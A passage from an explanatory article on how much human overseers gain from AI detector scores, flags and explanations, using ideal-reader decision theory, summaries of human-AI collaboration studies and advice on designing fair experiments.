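| 20% | 200 | 40 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 |

An overseer who has only the display to go on loses 100 points for a miss and 10 for a false alarm. If p is the chance of a target, saying yes is worthwhile when 100p is more than 10(1 − p), or when p is above 1 in 11 (9.1%). Since 13.5% of the items are targets, an ideal reader with no display says yes to everything. With the scores, they say yes only to the items at 20% and 80%. A flag that appears above 50% merges the three lower scores into one unflagged group. Only 6.1% of that group are targets, so the ideal reader says no to all of it, including the items at 20%.

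| Way of deciding | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 0 | 865 | 8,650 | 0 |
| Score, ideal use | 15 | 180 | 3,300 | 5,350 |
| Flag, ideal use | 55 | 20 | 5,700 | 2,950 |
| Flag, a quarter of flags rejected at random | 75 | 15 | 7,650 | 1,000 |

The score is worth 5,350 points. Replacing it with a flag removes 2,400 of them (45%), which is the loss from the display. The overseers in the last row lose another 1,950 (36%) by rejecting flags at random, which is the loss from use. They keep 19% of the score's value.

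The no-display row is a useful check on any experiment, because a score below it can't by itself show that people learned anything from what they saw. Every group in Boyd and colleagues' study of synthetic faces scored below that row, and only d' shows that they could tell the faces apart at all.

### Where the loss in use comes from

Suppose other overseers see all four scores but still say no to the items at 20%, and so lose 2,400 points. They may not distinguish these items from the ones at 5%, which Wu and colleagues call belief loss. Or they may see the difference but think a 20% chance is too low to act on, which is optimisation loss. A clearer display could help with belief loss, while telling people to say yes above 9% might be enough to fix optimisation loss.

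To tell the two causes apart, researchers can calculate how well an ideal reader would do using only the overseers' answers. If the overseers report probabilities of 3% for the items scored 5% and 7% for those scored 20%, their answers still separate the two groups. An ideal reader could recover all 2,400 points, so the whole loss is optimisation loss. If the overseers answer only yes or no, both groups get a no, and researchers can't tell which cause is responsible. Experiments should therefore ask for a probability as well as a decision.

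### Why the value depends on the costs and the reader

If a miss and a false alarm each carry a 10-point penalty, the ideal cut-off in the example rises to 50%, the same as the flag's. The score and the flag then both save 600 points, so the flag removes nothing. How much a display loses therefore can't be measured until someone sets the penalties.

When people can't agree on how serious each kind of error is, researchers can compare two displays at every possible cut-off. If one display does at least as well at all of them, it is at least as good however the errors are weighted. A score always does at least as well as a flag made from it, but two different detectors may each do better at some cut-offs.

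The value of an AI's flag also depends on what the reader already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. A positive from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but if their errors are independent, two positives mean an 83.1% chance. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, the AI's flag has no value on its own but is valuable to a doctor who has already examined the patient.

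Two pieces of information can each be useless alone but useful together. Seeing one of two tossed coins doesn't show whether they match, but seeing both does. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* that scoring signals one at a time will miss such combinations. Similarly, two steps in an agent's record can look harmless separately but suspicious together.

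### Information beyond people's own decisions

If people use a piece of information, it should show up in their decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, therefore treat the decisions D themselves as something an ideal reader could see, and ask how much a further signal V would add:

added value of V = R(D and V) − R(D).

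To estimate how much a signal could improve people's decisions, researchers train one model to predict the truth from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus the signal. They choose the best action under each prediction and compare the average payoffs. A small difference can mean either that people already use the signal or that it isn't informative.

They applied the method to 5,524 people's judgements of videos from a 2020 deepfake collection, made with and without help from a detector that was about 65% accurate. An ideal reader who saw only the detector's predictions would get about 65% of the total available value. That share would be 15% if the reader saw only the unaided judgements, and 30% if the reader saw only the judgements people made after seeing the predictions. The final judgements retained less than half of the detector's information. Badly scaled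 percentages can't explain this loss, because the ideal reader corrects for them. The total covers only the judgements, the predictions and seven hand-labelled features, such as blur and flicker, so a fuller description of the videos could lower all three shares.

The 2024 paper, which used the same data, found that people underused a flickering face more than any other feature, while the detector underused it least. Seeing the detector's prediction narrowed this gap, but much of it remained, perhaps because a percentage doesn't direct attention to flicker.

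In a second example, five chest X-ray models and radiologists' written reports each added information about heart problems that the other lacked. Software had reduced each report to labels of positive, negative or uncertain, so the original text may have contained some of the information the models seemed to add.

### From single items to highlights

The added value is an average over all items. The instance-level measure in the 2025 paper shows which items it comes from. For items where the signal is v, the measure compares the payoff of an ideal reader who knows both v and the human decision with the payoff of one who knows only the decision.

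For an overseer who follows the flag in the example above, learning that an item scored 20% changes their answer from no to yes and lowers the expected penalty from 20 points to 8. Learning any other score doesn't change the answer, so it adds nothing. The display's whole 2,400-point loss therefore comes from the 200 items that scored 20%, at 12 points each, and a designer could recover it by giving only those items a second kind of flag.

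Guo, Wu and colleagues used this measure to change what an explanation highlights. Their version of SHAP, ILIV-SHAP, divides the value a prediction adds for the person among the features, rather than dividing the prediction. Each feature's credit is its average contribution to that value across every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. A feature that moved the prediction a lot gets little credit if people already allow for its effect.

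They tested it on 421 Americans recruited online, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's. Two of the six house features had their names hidden and their scales changed, so people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs' average errors were almost equal (14.3% and 14.5%), but the six-feature AI had more information that people's own guesses lacked. The table shows how far people's average error fell, in percentage points.

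| AI | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The AI with more to add helped people more in the groups with highlights, but slightly less in the groups without them. Across all groups, the improvements were 6.24 and 5.96 points, and the researchers' test found no significant difference (p = 0.555). They still conclude that the AI with more to add helped people more.

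The highlights themselves added about a point with the six-feature AI (p = 0.002 against SHAP alone). With the four-feature AI, people who saw the highlights improved by about a point less than people with no explanation. The published p-values match a calculation that treats each person's 12 guesses as independent. The guesses are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers also built the advantage into the task by hiding what two features meant, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

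### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. If X is the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

X and Ŷ completely determine Z, so the reader could have worked out Z from them. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who has everything the model used.

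The proof assumes that the reader already knows how the model behaves. Someone deciding whether a classifier is fit for use doesn't know this, and can learn from a saliency map that the classifier relies on snow. The theorem applies more directly to an overseer judging single items with a familiar detector.

Real overseers don't extract everything from an image, so an explanation can still help them, and the paper describes two ways. First, a person may read the image imperfectly, and the explanation gives them part of its content with less effort, as when a box makes a tired doctor look at the edge of a lung. Second, a person may reason well but choose badly, and the explanation helps them judge whether the prediction is right by letting them compare the highlighted features with what they know. Someone who knows nothing about the task or the model can't make that comparison, so they can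 benefit only if the explanation directly conveys the answer, for example by giving the chance that the AI is right.

In practice, the three researchers recommend measuring three quantities in order:

- how much an ideal reader could gain from the input, compared with knowing only the prevalence
- how much of that gain people's unaided decisions leave unused
- how much people's results change when they see the explanation

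If either of the first two is close to zero, testing explanations on that task is a waste of effort. A reanalysis of earlier experiments illustrates this. When people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, explanations had little to add to their judgements and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, people left most of the information unused, and highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.

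But highlighting ten random words raised it by 7 points, and the 95% intervals overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to 10). Most of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words the software highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to follow a verdict that was usually right.

The paper's last example concerns detecting whether a language model was trained on toxic comments. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, took the place of the human judge, so the example shows how to do the calculation but gives no evidence about people.

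### Counting the same evidence twice

The 83.1% chance of disease in the earlier example depends on the doctor and the AI making independent errors. If the AI always reacted to exactly the same signs as the doctor, its flag would add no information, and the chance would stay at 6.5%. A doctor who treated the flag as new evidence would treat a patient who was very probably healthy.

Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and work out its cost in a simple model. The person and the AI estimate a number, such as the size of a tumour, and each averages some cues from a common pool. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision (one divided by the variance) of what everyone knows beforehand, of the person's evidence and of the AI's. Working alone, the person has an average squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). If they add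 the AI's estimate as though it were independent, the error becomes

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

An ideal person would count only the new part of the AI's evidence, which has a precision of (1 − λ)² ÷ (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H). The table gives the errors for a weak AI with τ_A = 0.4, when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person's error without the AI is 0.500.

| Overlap | Ideal combination | AI treated as fresh evidence |
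|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 50% | 0.474 | 0.486 |
| 80% | 0.495 | 0.528 |

At 80% overlap, the person gains 0.005 from the AI's new information but loses 0.033 to double counting, so they do worse with the AI than without it. In this model, a weak AI does harm whenever the person already has more than half of its evidence. A stronger AI can make up for the double counting, but at 80% overlap its precision would have to exceed 1.2, and an AI that precise does better alone.

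Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. They derive this from their assumptions and ran no new experiment to test it. The overseer in their model weights the AI's estimate as if it were independent of the overseer's own evidence, but people in the dot experiments gave a good detector too little weight. When an AI's evidence overlaps heavily with their own, that habit could accidentally bring them closer to the right answer.

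An overseer can also double count evidence on a single screen, by treating a 95% score and a red patch over the lung as two separate reasons to say yes when both come from the same model.

### Designing a fair test of a display

Researchers should give people enough information to use a display well before blaming them for using it badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which claimed to find flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 had at least one condition in which participants got the information an ideal reader would need. Participants need to know the prevalence, how the display relates to the truth (a set of worked examples can convey both) and how the researchers will score their answers. If they don't know the scoring, some may try to avoid misses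 and others false alarms, and the difference may look like bias.

The researchers should also judge each choice by what the person could have known at the time. Taking an umbrella when rain is forecast isn't a mistake just because the day stays dry. If they pay participants by a scoring rule, they should use the same rule to evaluate them.

Participants' pay also has to make the display worth reading. In a hypothetical experiment about salting a car park before frost, Wu and colleagues calculate that an ideal participant would earn $0.920 per decision without looking at the forecast and $0.943 after studying it. Ignoring the forecast would lose a participant only about two cents per decision, so poor results would be weak evidence that the forecast was badly displayed.

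To test a saliency map, the researchers could assign people at random to four groups: no AI, the verdict alone, the verdict with the map, and the verdict with a random map. They could get the detector's own results without participants.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone and no AI | Effect of the verdict |
| Verdict with map and verdict alone | Effect of adding the map |
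| Verdict with map and verdict with random map | Whether the map's content matters |
| Verdict with map and detector alone | Whether the person improves on the detector |

Separate groups prevent the order effects that made Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment harder to interpret. All four groups should see the same items, with targets about as common as they are in the overseer's real work.

The hardest requirement to meet is including enough wrong verdicts. Suppose people catch 60% of a detector's errors when they see only the verdict, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. They need about 390 wrong verdicts per group. If the detector is wrong 5% of the time, each group must make 7,800 judgements, which is 78 people judging 100 items each. The actual number is somewhat higher because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Adding extra errors, as Taib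 and colleagues did with mammograms, reduces the number of judgements needed, but participants who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Researchers should report sensitivity (d') and the response criterion separately for finding the target and for catching the detector's mistakes, since a display can improve one and harm the other. They should also record how long people look, to tell whether a gain came from the display or from the extra time. They should average participants' confidence separately for correct decisions and for missed errors, which is how the problem with the redesigned Magentic-UI screen was found.

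### Limits of the ideal reader

Hiding information never helps an ideal reader, so a designer can't use the benchmark to decide what to leave out for a hurried reader. A large loss from people not using what a display shows also doesn't guarantee that any redesign would recover it.

People may also know things the researchers didn't record, such as how ill a patient looked, so a doctor could beat the supposed upper limit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests testing this by adding people's decisions to the recorded information and checking whether the ideal reader improves. If so, the limit should include those decisions.

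Small samples cause errors too. Suppose only 10 items in a study have a score of 5%, and the score is accurate. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the 10 is a target. If so, the observed rate would be 10% or more, which is above the 9.1% cut-off in the example, so the calculation would wrongly treat yes as the ideal answer.

This problem is most severe for images and long texts, because each one usually appears only once. An ideal reader that learned from such data would memorise every answer and score 100%, so people's loss in use would look very large. To avoid this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar items and accept only groupings that work about equally well on data held back from the calculation. But grouping discards details that participants can still see in the original images, so they can outperform the "ideal" reader, and the estimated loss in use can be negative.
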